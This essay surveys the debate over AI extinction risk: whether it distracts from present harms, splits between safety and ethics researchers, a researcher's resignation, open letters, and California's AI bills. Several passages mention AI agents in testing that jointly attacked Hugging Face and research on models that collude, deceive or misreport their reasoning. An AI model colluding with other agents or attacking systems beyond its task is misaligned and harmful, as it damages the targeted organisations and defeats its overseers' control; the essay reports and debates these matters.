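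In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, written two days after the Riemann proof, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) tries to describe a skepticism that avoids complacency. He leans towards doubting three claims that many people in AI safety make: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world within years. He doubts them partly because extraordinary changes seldom happen. But he thinks the best objections count only against the predicted speed and scale of change, and that a responsible skeptic must admit that the people who are alarmed may be right about those too.

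Williams cites METR's measure of AI progress, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the best models complete half the time. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three or four months since 2024. Most jobs need a higher success rate. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, one that completes a 34-hour task half the time will complete a one-hour task 98% of the time. Going from one hour to 34 takes about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, AI would reach 98% reliability on a given task about 20 months after it reached 50%. On this simple model, the unreliability that Marcus describes is real but would delay AI by less than two years. Tasks that depend on vision or on judgement that nobody can check may take far longer.

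Predicting the direction of AI progress is easier than predicting its dates, and governments need to know whether they have three years or thirty. Williams's three claims also omit the one most important to the original dispute, that a superintelligence would harm anyone. Pinker could therefore accept all three and still expect a superintelligence to do as its owners ask.

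## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harm

In November 2026, Steven Pinker complained that talk of doom distracts people from cyberattacks and biological threats. Kate Crawford had made much the same objection ten years earlier on behalf of people already being harmed by racist and sexist software. This distraction argument claims that talk of extinction takes attention, money or legislation away from harm that is already happening. Much of the argument is about newspapers, budgets and research papers, so people can test those parts without knowing how a superintelligence would behave.

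### Four premises

One of the fullest versions comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. Three of them work at universities in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Attention is limited, and so are research money and time for making laws.
2. Talk of extinction uses some of them up.
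3. Present harm therefore gets less than it otherwise would.
4. Present harm matters more.

Attention is limited, as Richards and colleagues point out: governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers cannot study every danger. But people divide their attention among everything they care about, not just the dangers of AI. Someone who spends ten extra minutes reading about extinction may spend ten fewer reading about facial recognition or watching football. Talk of extinction draws attention from present harm only if a good part of that time would otherwise have gone to harms such as facial recognition.

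Some work also helps with both kinds of danger. Richards and colleagues themselves want research on AI that manipulates people, which would help against both today's fraudsters and a scheming superintelligence. They worry more about remedies that conflict, such as limits on openly released models, which might help against a runaway machine but, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue, would give a few companies more power. That conflict is real, but it doesn't come from limited attention.

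In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined whether extinction talk had done the damage critics blame on it. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation. Technology executives were prominent in policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives had been too, and they usually played danger down. AI companies still reacted to present failures that embarrassed them. In February 2024, for example, Google switched off an image generator that had produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes in the same year that he vetoed one about catastrophic risks.

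Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they admit that some trade-offs may exist. The argument depends on how much attention present harm would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, and their examples show only that it still gets some. The examples end in 2024. Swoboda's coauthor Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction.

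### What alarming headlines do to readers

The best experimental evidence is about the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

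Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various results were within ten years, and how much those results would matter. Compared with the control group, the extinction headlines changed the ratings by these amounts:

| Statement | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
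| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter a lot | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few results were likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only three of these figures remained statistically significant: the two for existential catastrophe and the 0.18 in Study 1. So the extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 points, narrowly missed the corrected threshold and did not appear in the larger Study 3.

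This is good evidence against the simple version of the argument, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because participants rated each danger separately and could rate them all highly. Suppose an official has ten hours a week for AI and divides them in proportion to her worry about each danger. At first she rates bias 8 and extinction 3, so bias gets a little over seven hours. Then she reads an alarming article and raises extinction to 5. She is as worried about bias as before, but now gives it only about six hours.

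The participants also read only a few headlines, and only once. Nobody has tested the effect of years of news coverage of extinction by experiment, and a survey of the public can't show what grant committees, editors or parliaments would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly treats the result as evidence against distraction of individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it cites the same experiment to declare that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

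Talk of extinction may not have taken much of the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025) that messages about extinction had failed to mobilise people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more promise in those about nearer dangers, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

### Two communities of researchers

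Research agendas are easier to check, because researchers publish. Most people who study AI's dangers belong to either the AI ethics community, which mainly studies the social harm that existing systems do, or the AI safety community, which mainly studies misaligned or dangerous advanced systems.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified a paper as safety or ethics if all its keywords came from that field's list. Only 9.5% of the papers used keywords from both lists.

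They also found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined two people from the same camp, compared with about half if pairing were random. But this figure overstates the divide. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists, and the calculation seems to leave these people out or assign each of them to a side. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links within their own camp and ethics authors had 68.2%, which gives exactly 83.1% overall if every author counted belongs to one camp or the other.

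Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so the divide explains little of the concentration.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what the AI ethics and AI safety communities write about. They took every paper from the two main ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no such conferences, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to a collection of published safety papers. This gave them 3,555 papers. A language model scored how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and the researchers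 checked 272 of the scores themselves.

On this measure, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged" from the other field. A paper about unfair loan decisions usually has no reason to discuss runaway machines, so disengagement doesn't necessarily mean a refusal to talk. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's whole approach, though ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers.

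The two fields have more in common than their researchers seem to notice. Researchers in both try to explain what models are doing, distrust benchmarks, and study how systems fail in unfamiliar conditions. They also want machines to learn what people value, although ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose values those are.

Each field also neglects some subjects. Safety researchers seldom write about people who can't appeal an automated decision, software that manages workers, or data that companies collect without consent. Ethics researchers seldom write about machines that collude, improve themselves or misreport their own reasoning. Even researchers who draw on both fields have mostly overlooked the safety of many AI systems acting together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found six papers that addressed it and engaged with both fields, all from before OpenAI's agents worked together against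 Hugging Face.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) focuses on the neglect of racism. Silva used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. About 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

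Definitions explain part of this gap, because Silva's instructions classified most work on social bias as ethics. As a check, Silva looked at the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, and only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Yet several of the 254 found that filters for toxic language, a common safety measure, harm speakers of African American English in particular. A safety researcher who never reads the ethics literature might build such a filter and consider it a success.

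Catastrophe was nearly as rare a topic in Silva's safety papers. Only 28 of them were mainly about biological risks, dangerous abilities, deception or the control of disobedient systems. Nearly three quarters were about how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. Much of the research on catastrophe appears outside conferences, so 28 is too low a count for the whole field. Still, so few papers at these conferences were about anything close to extinction that the topic can hardly have crowded out work on discrimination there.

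Silva's counts over time can support either side:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Ethics as a share of the two combined | 90% | 49% |

Ethics researchers published nearly four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, and ethics kept roughly the same share of all papers at the ten conferences, between 5% and 7%. However, ethics fell from nearly all of the research on AI's dangers to less than half, and paper counts can't rule out that it would have grown faster without competition from safety research. But safety research grew fastest just after ChatGPT appeared, when researchers had a new kind of system to study, so it is hard to say how much of its growth came from talk of extinction.

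The communities may also be divided for reasons unrelated to extinction. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to see less value in studies of human subjects, and they worked with other disciplines less often. A researcher who trusts only automated tests will miss much present harm, even if she has never thought about extinction.

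### Which harm comes first

If talk of extinction does draw attention from present harm, that is a mistake only if present harm deserves the attention more. Richards and colleagues think it does, because the suffering is real and a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely. They do not want research on extinction to stop, but they deny that it should be a global priority. Like Oren Etzioni, they compare the argument for making it one to Pascal's wager, and they note that society spends little on deflecting asteroids.

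The case for attending to extinction risk doesn't depend on infinite stakes, as Pascal's wager does. The expected loss is eight million lives if the chance of extinction is one in 1,000, but only eight if it is one in a billion. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but the two sides disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction. Skeptics can't avoid that dispute by calling talk of extinction a distraction, because anyone who says present harm matters more has already taken a side in it.

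Some people who fear extinction rank it above present harms. Silva quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who said that replacement by much smarter machines was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva answers that racism has already been catastrophic for Black people, and that researchers who call one harm a catastrophe and another a bias are deciding whose suffering counts.

Others see no need to choose between present harm and extinction risk. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked in reply why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes such connections, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh later did in her account of accumulating harms. If present harm makes a society worse at handling other dangers,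 reducing that harm also lowers the risk of extinction. This weakens the distraction argument, but it also gives people who fear extinction a reason to spend more on present harm than they usually do.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 a resignation put extinction on front pages. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September after three years there and at OpenAI, according to *A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026). He wrote on X that the companies were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

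Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that Coxon's posts had 173 million views by 25 September. Johnston also cites polling that suggests AI gained more importance for the public in one week than in the entire previous year. Talk of extinction can therefore bring new attention to AI as well as compete for existing attention, though the polling doesn't show how much of the new attention went to subjects such as bias or working conditions.

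The affair also revived a separate charge, that talk of extinction serves the companies. In one version, the warning advertises their products, because an AI that could kill everyone sounds capable enough to run a business. In another, headlines about extinction leave less room for headlines about plagiarism or the water that data centres use. In a third, frightened governments may let only a few large companies build AI.

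Gary Marcus's version that month was that doomers have made the AI companies richer. This is a claim about the effect of their warnings, so it can be true even if nobody is lying. Marcus himself did not want to help the companies. He called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, according to Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*.

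The science writer Philip Ball went further in October, arguing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public. He says the companies exploited old tales about intelligent machines and promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He also complains that journalists repeated Coxon's and Hubinger's claims without asking where they came from. That is a reasonable complaint, since people who build a technology are not automatically experts on its effect on society. But the industry did not start the story. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge told versions of it decades before these companies existed, and Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book.

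### Sincere warnings and profitable ones

A warning can be sincere and still make money for someone. Most of the evidence in this dispute is about sincerity, and there is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) alleges that Coxon feared AGI long before he joined the companies and went public with help from a network of press-savvy effective altruists, but even he calls the fear heartfelt. Ball also thinks the companies now seem to believe their own myth.

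Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds evidence from before there was any money to make. In October 2013, Dario Amodei was debating with Eliezer Yudkowsky how to deal with the danger of superintelligence, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before Amodei worked in technology. Alexander also contrasts Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn of disaster, with Yann LeCun, who isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander overstates his case when he writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton worked at Google and didn't feel free to speak until he resigned.

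Alexander's broadest evidence is a 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey shows that concern extends beyond company employees, but Alexander gives no separate figure for those employees to support his claim that independent experts are "just as concerned" as they are.

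Thomas Dietterich, who had called for work on nearer risks in 2015, distrusts this series of surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that he refused to take part in the previous one, in which half of the 2,778 researchers who responded put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more. Dietterich objected that many questions were written from the point of view of someone who already fears extinction, and that some told respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. If a researcher answers 10% on that assumption but thinks there is only an even chance that such a machine will ever exist, her real estimate of disaster from it is 5%. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully.

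The survey's sample is also a problem. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and only about one in seven replied. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, a survey in which 50% of respondents were worried would mean that only about 33% of those invited were. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the two main AI ethics conferences, where one would expect to find more skeptics.

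Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider extinction a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Her answer is good enough for Alexander's purpose, because even if only a third of researchers were concerned, that would be far too many academics for a company plot. Dietterich's objections matter more when people quote these surveys as evidence of how likely extinction is.

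It is much harder to establish whether the warnings are profitable. Swoboda and colleagues think they would be a risky strategy, because frightened politicians may regulate the companies at once. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety problems. A company that profited from every warning would not need such agreements. But a company might well gain from warnings that its technology is immensely powerful and lose from warnings that it handles the technology badly. Coxon delivered both at once. Newport, who is as angry with the companies as Marcus is, doesn't think profit explains their conduct at all. He believes they are acting against market interest and suspects that an ideology drives them.

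Warnings can also bring in money without anyone planning it. If investors prefer founders who believe they are building the most powerful technology in history, those founders will get the money, and many of them will sincerely be afraid of what they are building. Amodei was already worried in 2013, which shows that he didn't invent the fear to sell a product, but the fear may still have helped to sell one later.

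### The campaign against the warnings

Part of the industry evidently considers the warnings bad for business. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from X, most of them from September 2026, in which people attacked those who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and found that each rose sharply right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with ties to the AI industry, to political organisations it funds, or to the White House. One belonged to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had made the charge of self-interest in 2023.

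Johnston concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings, and that some frequent critics had no known link to the industry, including a few on the left who dismissed safety fears as industry hype. Because he searched for the attacks and then looked at who was making them, his method can show that industry figures took part, but not what share of the criticism came from them. A sudden jump doesn't prove coordination either, because thousands of people may react to the same news on the same day.

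His findings still count against the idea that talk of extinction serves the industry as a whole. A licensing system might suit a large company that can afford the lawyers but ruin the start-ups that a venture capital firm invests in. A sincere warning may therefore earn money for one part of the industry while costing another a great deal.

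## Which letters and laws each side supported

People who disagree about what AI will do can still want the same rule for different reasons. Since 2015, skeptics and people who fear extinction have been able to support the same open letters and a Californian bill. Signatures are crude evidence of what people believe, since people sign for their own reasons and organisers don't always check names. But signing is a public commitment, and those who refuse often explain why.

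### From research to a pause

In the first letter, in January 2015, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers asked only for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial", according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The signatories listed on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Elon Musk, but also Yann LeCun, Oren Etzioni, Toby Walsh and Thomas Dietterich. The letter did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and it proposed no law. The research could be useful to people worried about either brittle software or superintelligence, so neither group had to change its views to support it.

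In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which would cost companies money. It called on governments to step in if the laboratories refused. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The letter also asked for new regulators, outside audits, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-made material and liability for harm.

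The organisers of the open letter calling for a pause on AI development confirmed that Gary Marcus had signed it, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. LeCun's name also appeared, but his signature was fake, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Scott Aaronson wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that many of the real signatories "probably agree with each other about little else".

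Marcus did not think language models were close to AGI. He explained in *The Open Letter Controversy* that he signed the letter because unreliable systems were spreading very fast, with no regulation and irresponsible companies in charge. He found the letter imperfect and overexcited, but thought that doing nothing was worse. He added that many signatories were at least as worried about the short term as about the long term.

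The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as evidence for the same claim, that AI poses profound risks. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) condemned the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from companies to software. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants at automated borders and artists whose work companies had taken.

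Gebru and her colleagues went too far when they wrote that the pause letter addressed none of the harms already happening. It mentions propaganda and lost jobs, and it proposes watermarks, which they also wanted. But a pause would have done nothing for the Kenyans who worked on OpenAI's filter. Gebru's group objected to how companies were building AI, which a six-month delay would not have changed.

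### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it called for no particular measure. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Eric Horvitz, co-chair of the skeptical AAAI panel of 2009, also signed. He had long favoured precautions, so his signature need not mean that he had changed his mind.

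LeCun and Marcus were missing from the list of signatories, The Decoder noted. According to the Taipei Times (2023), Marcus found the extinction scenarios too vague and asked why people who believed in them were building the technology at all. He had therefore signed the demand for a halt but not the sentence about extinction. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the sentence about extinction but not the demand for a halt.

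### The case for openness

On 31 October 2023, just before a British government summit on AI safety, Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Much of the dispute was about open weights, the practice of publishing a model's internal numbers so that anyone can download, study and change the model. The signatories admitted that criminals could abuse such models, but argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that rushing into the wrong regulation can concentrate power.

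LeCun signed, and so did Arvind Narayanan and Blake Richards, who had argued that extinction was a distraction. Other signatories included Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, all critics of the industry, and a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. An investor may want open models because start-ups can build on them, while auditors such as Raji need access to the systems they examine.

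Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, signed both this statement supporting openness and the one on extinction. People can therefore support openness without doubting superintelligence, though most of the skeptics who signed held both views.

### California's bill

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener tried to write some of these general wishes into law. His bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

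Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. Marcus did too, although he thought it did not go nearly far enough. LeCun opposed it, as did Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, two prominent computer scientists. Ng argued that the law should regulate how AI is used instead of the technology itself, since the same electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Li feared that companies would stop publishing models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them, which would hurt universities most.

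Ng's comparison works when somebody chooses a use. It is less helpful for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were still in testing and nobody had chosen that use. Li's objection was stronger. Legislators had amended the bill so that developers didn't need to shut down copies outside their control, but a developer could still be sued over a copy that somebody else had modified.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. His objection about size was reasonable, because if the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell tenfold a year, a model equal to one that cost $100 million would cost $1 million two years later and fall outside the law. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large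 developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require outside audits.

### Banning a machine that nobody has built

The next letter went further than a pause. On 22 October 2025, people from across politics called for a ban on superintelligence (Nolan 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). Under the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the ban would end only with "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as expected. The economist Daron Acemoğlu was a more surprising signatory. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026) lists him among the Nobel laureates.

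In 2021 Scott Alexander criticized Acemoğlu for arguing as if AI's present dangers meant it could not be dangerous later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* Acemoğlu's main concern has been AI's effect on work. When he signed a separate statement by economists in July 2026, he called the pursuit of AGI an agenda for "displacing humans from meaningful work", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). If he supported the ban in 2025 for the same reason, he was worried that AI might work as its makers hoped.

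Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that skeptics would lose little from the proposed ban on superintelligence, because anyone who thinks the technology is decades away should expect a ban to stop nothing for decades. The policy analyst Dean Ball answered that any detailed version "would not feel nice to sign". He feared it would require a global authority with almost unchecked power, and he couldn't see how ordinary research would continue if people had to prove safety first.

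Mowshowitz is right about a ban on superintelligence itself. But inspectors have to act before anyone builds it, so they need a list of forbidden experiments, and a skeptic may well think those experiments are harmless and useful.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) considered superintelligence remote and other AI risks more urgent, but it similarly called it extremely risky to build superintelligence before making progress on misalignment. Its main reassurance was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That is now out of date, so by the paper's reasoning, there is less time than it assumed.

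In March 2026 *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeated the ban as one of 33 principles, alongside rules against monopolies, protection for children and criminal penalties for some executives. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, signed it, as did Acemoğlu and the American Federation of Teachers. Bengio, Russell and Roman Yampolskiy also signed. The longer list gave critics of corporate power more to support, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence of support for any one principle.

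### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter was for employees of these companies, so the absence of Marcus or Pinker is not evidence of their views.

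A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that keep going, and the danger remains. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives this as the reason for seeking a common mechanism. In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked companies to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders would verify, because government might be too slow. That month, Amodei said the industry needed to slow down, and Altman said development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

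### Newport's reason to intervene

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made a similar demand, though he started from the opposite belief. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to build a superintelligence, which may not be possible. He adds that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way.

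His example is the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI gave agents dangerous abilities and put only weak barriers around them because it wanted to pass a hacking test that it saw as a step towards superintelligence. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he thinks companies could avoid even that if they concentrated on useful products. He adds that many of the best AI systems have little to do with language models, so restraining these two companies would not stop progress in AI.

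Newport's argument about harm does not depend on his view of superintelligence. Spanish expeditions ruined villages while looking for El Dorado, even though the city did not exist. Newport's confidence about the technology is the weakest part of his case. He dismisses self-improving AI as a story futurists have told since the 1960s, but the age of an idea is not evidence against it, and AI models already help build their successors.

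He may also be wrong about the motive. He mentions that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have added to the pressure, and the executives Marcus accused had reportedly wanted to release their models on time. The motive matters for policy because heavy fines should change the behaviour of companies that take risks for money, but companies that believe they are saving the world may think a fine is worth paying, and only direct limits on what they build will work.

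### Where agreement holds

| Measure | Support | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Marcus, Gebru, Pinker, Etzioni, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the organisers of the pause letter | Whether developers should pay for what others do with open models |
| Incident reporting | Narayanan and Kapoor, and SB 1047's supporters | Which harms count |
| Outside testing | Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI 2027 team and the organisers of the pause letter | What to test for, and who gets access |
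| Licensing | Altman; Marcus wants an agency to oversee AI | Whether it would protect large companies from competition |
| Open weights | LeCun, Narayanan, Buolamwini and Raji | Whether anyone could undo a mistake after release |
| A pause or ban | Bengio and Russell; Marcus in 2023; Acemoğlu for superintelligence | Whether the danger is real enough to justify the cost |

The two sides agree most on liability, because a company can be made to pay for harm whether the cause was a biased program, a careless manager or an AI agent that didn't follow instructions. Incident reporting is less neutral, because the law has to define an incident. SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risk, and loss of control counts when it kills or injures someone. A company whose hiring program marks down women would not have to report that under SB 53. A critic such as Gebru could therefore support incident reporting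 in principle but find that SB 53 leaves out most of what she studies.

People are divided over outside testing in a similar way. An auditor looking for discrimination needs data about different groups, while one looking for deception may need to read a model's private reasoning. A law could require both audits, although a company would rather pay for only one.

Doubt about superintelligence explains much of the opposition to a pause, but not the dispute over licensing. In a passage quoted by Mozilla, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that licensing would "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks". They would still object if they expected more powerful machines, because their objection is about who would control them. Marcus also distrusts the large companies, but he thinks a public agency should oversee them. The disagreement is partly about whether regulators would restrain those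 companies or end up serving them.

The dispute over open weights is narrower than it sounds, and is mainly about whether society could recover from a bad release. Anthropic, for example, has said that it never advocated banning open weights, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

### Can they write a law together?

Critics of these alliances argue that people who disagree about what is wrong will split as soon as somebody drafts a rule. The economist Noah Smith made a version of this objection on his blog, Noahpinion, when he refused to sign a vague statement by economists about AI. He wrote that its organisers might later publish specific policies, and that readers would associate him with those too. The Project Liberty Institute signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* but added that its liability provisions would need more work.

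According to Mowshowitz, Max Tegmark answered that people demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is much easier to regulate. Both points are fair. A general demand can create pressure for a law, but an inspector can establish a child's age more easily than a program's future abilities.

The alliance held together better over SB 1047, its best test so far, than the objection implies. Marcus and Bengio still agreed on the bill after Wiener had specified its thresholds and penalties, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it too. LeCun opposed it, but he had never joined the campaign for a pause, so his opposition did not break up an existing coalition. However, the bill let companies keep building models if they took precautions, so its supporters did not have to agree on when a ban should end.

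Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could split if engineers found a convincing way to control it. Bengio might then accept that his condition had been met, while Acemoğlu could still object that superintelligence would take people's jobs. Unions and churches once had a similar alliance when they campaigned together for shops to close on Sundays, the unions for a day of rest and the churches for the sabbath. A proposal to give workers Tuesday off instead would have divided them, because it would not have protected the sabbath.
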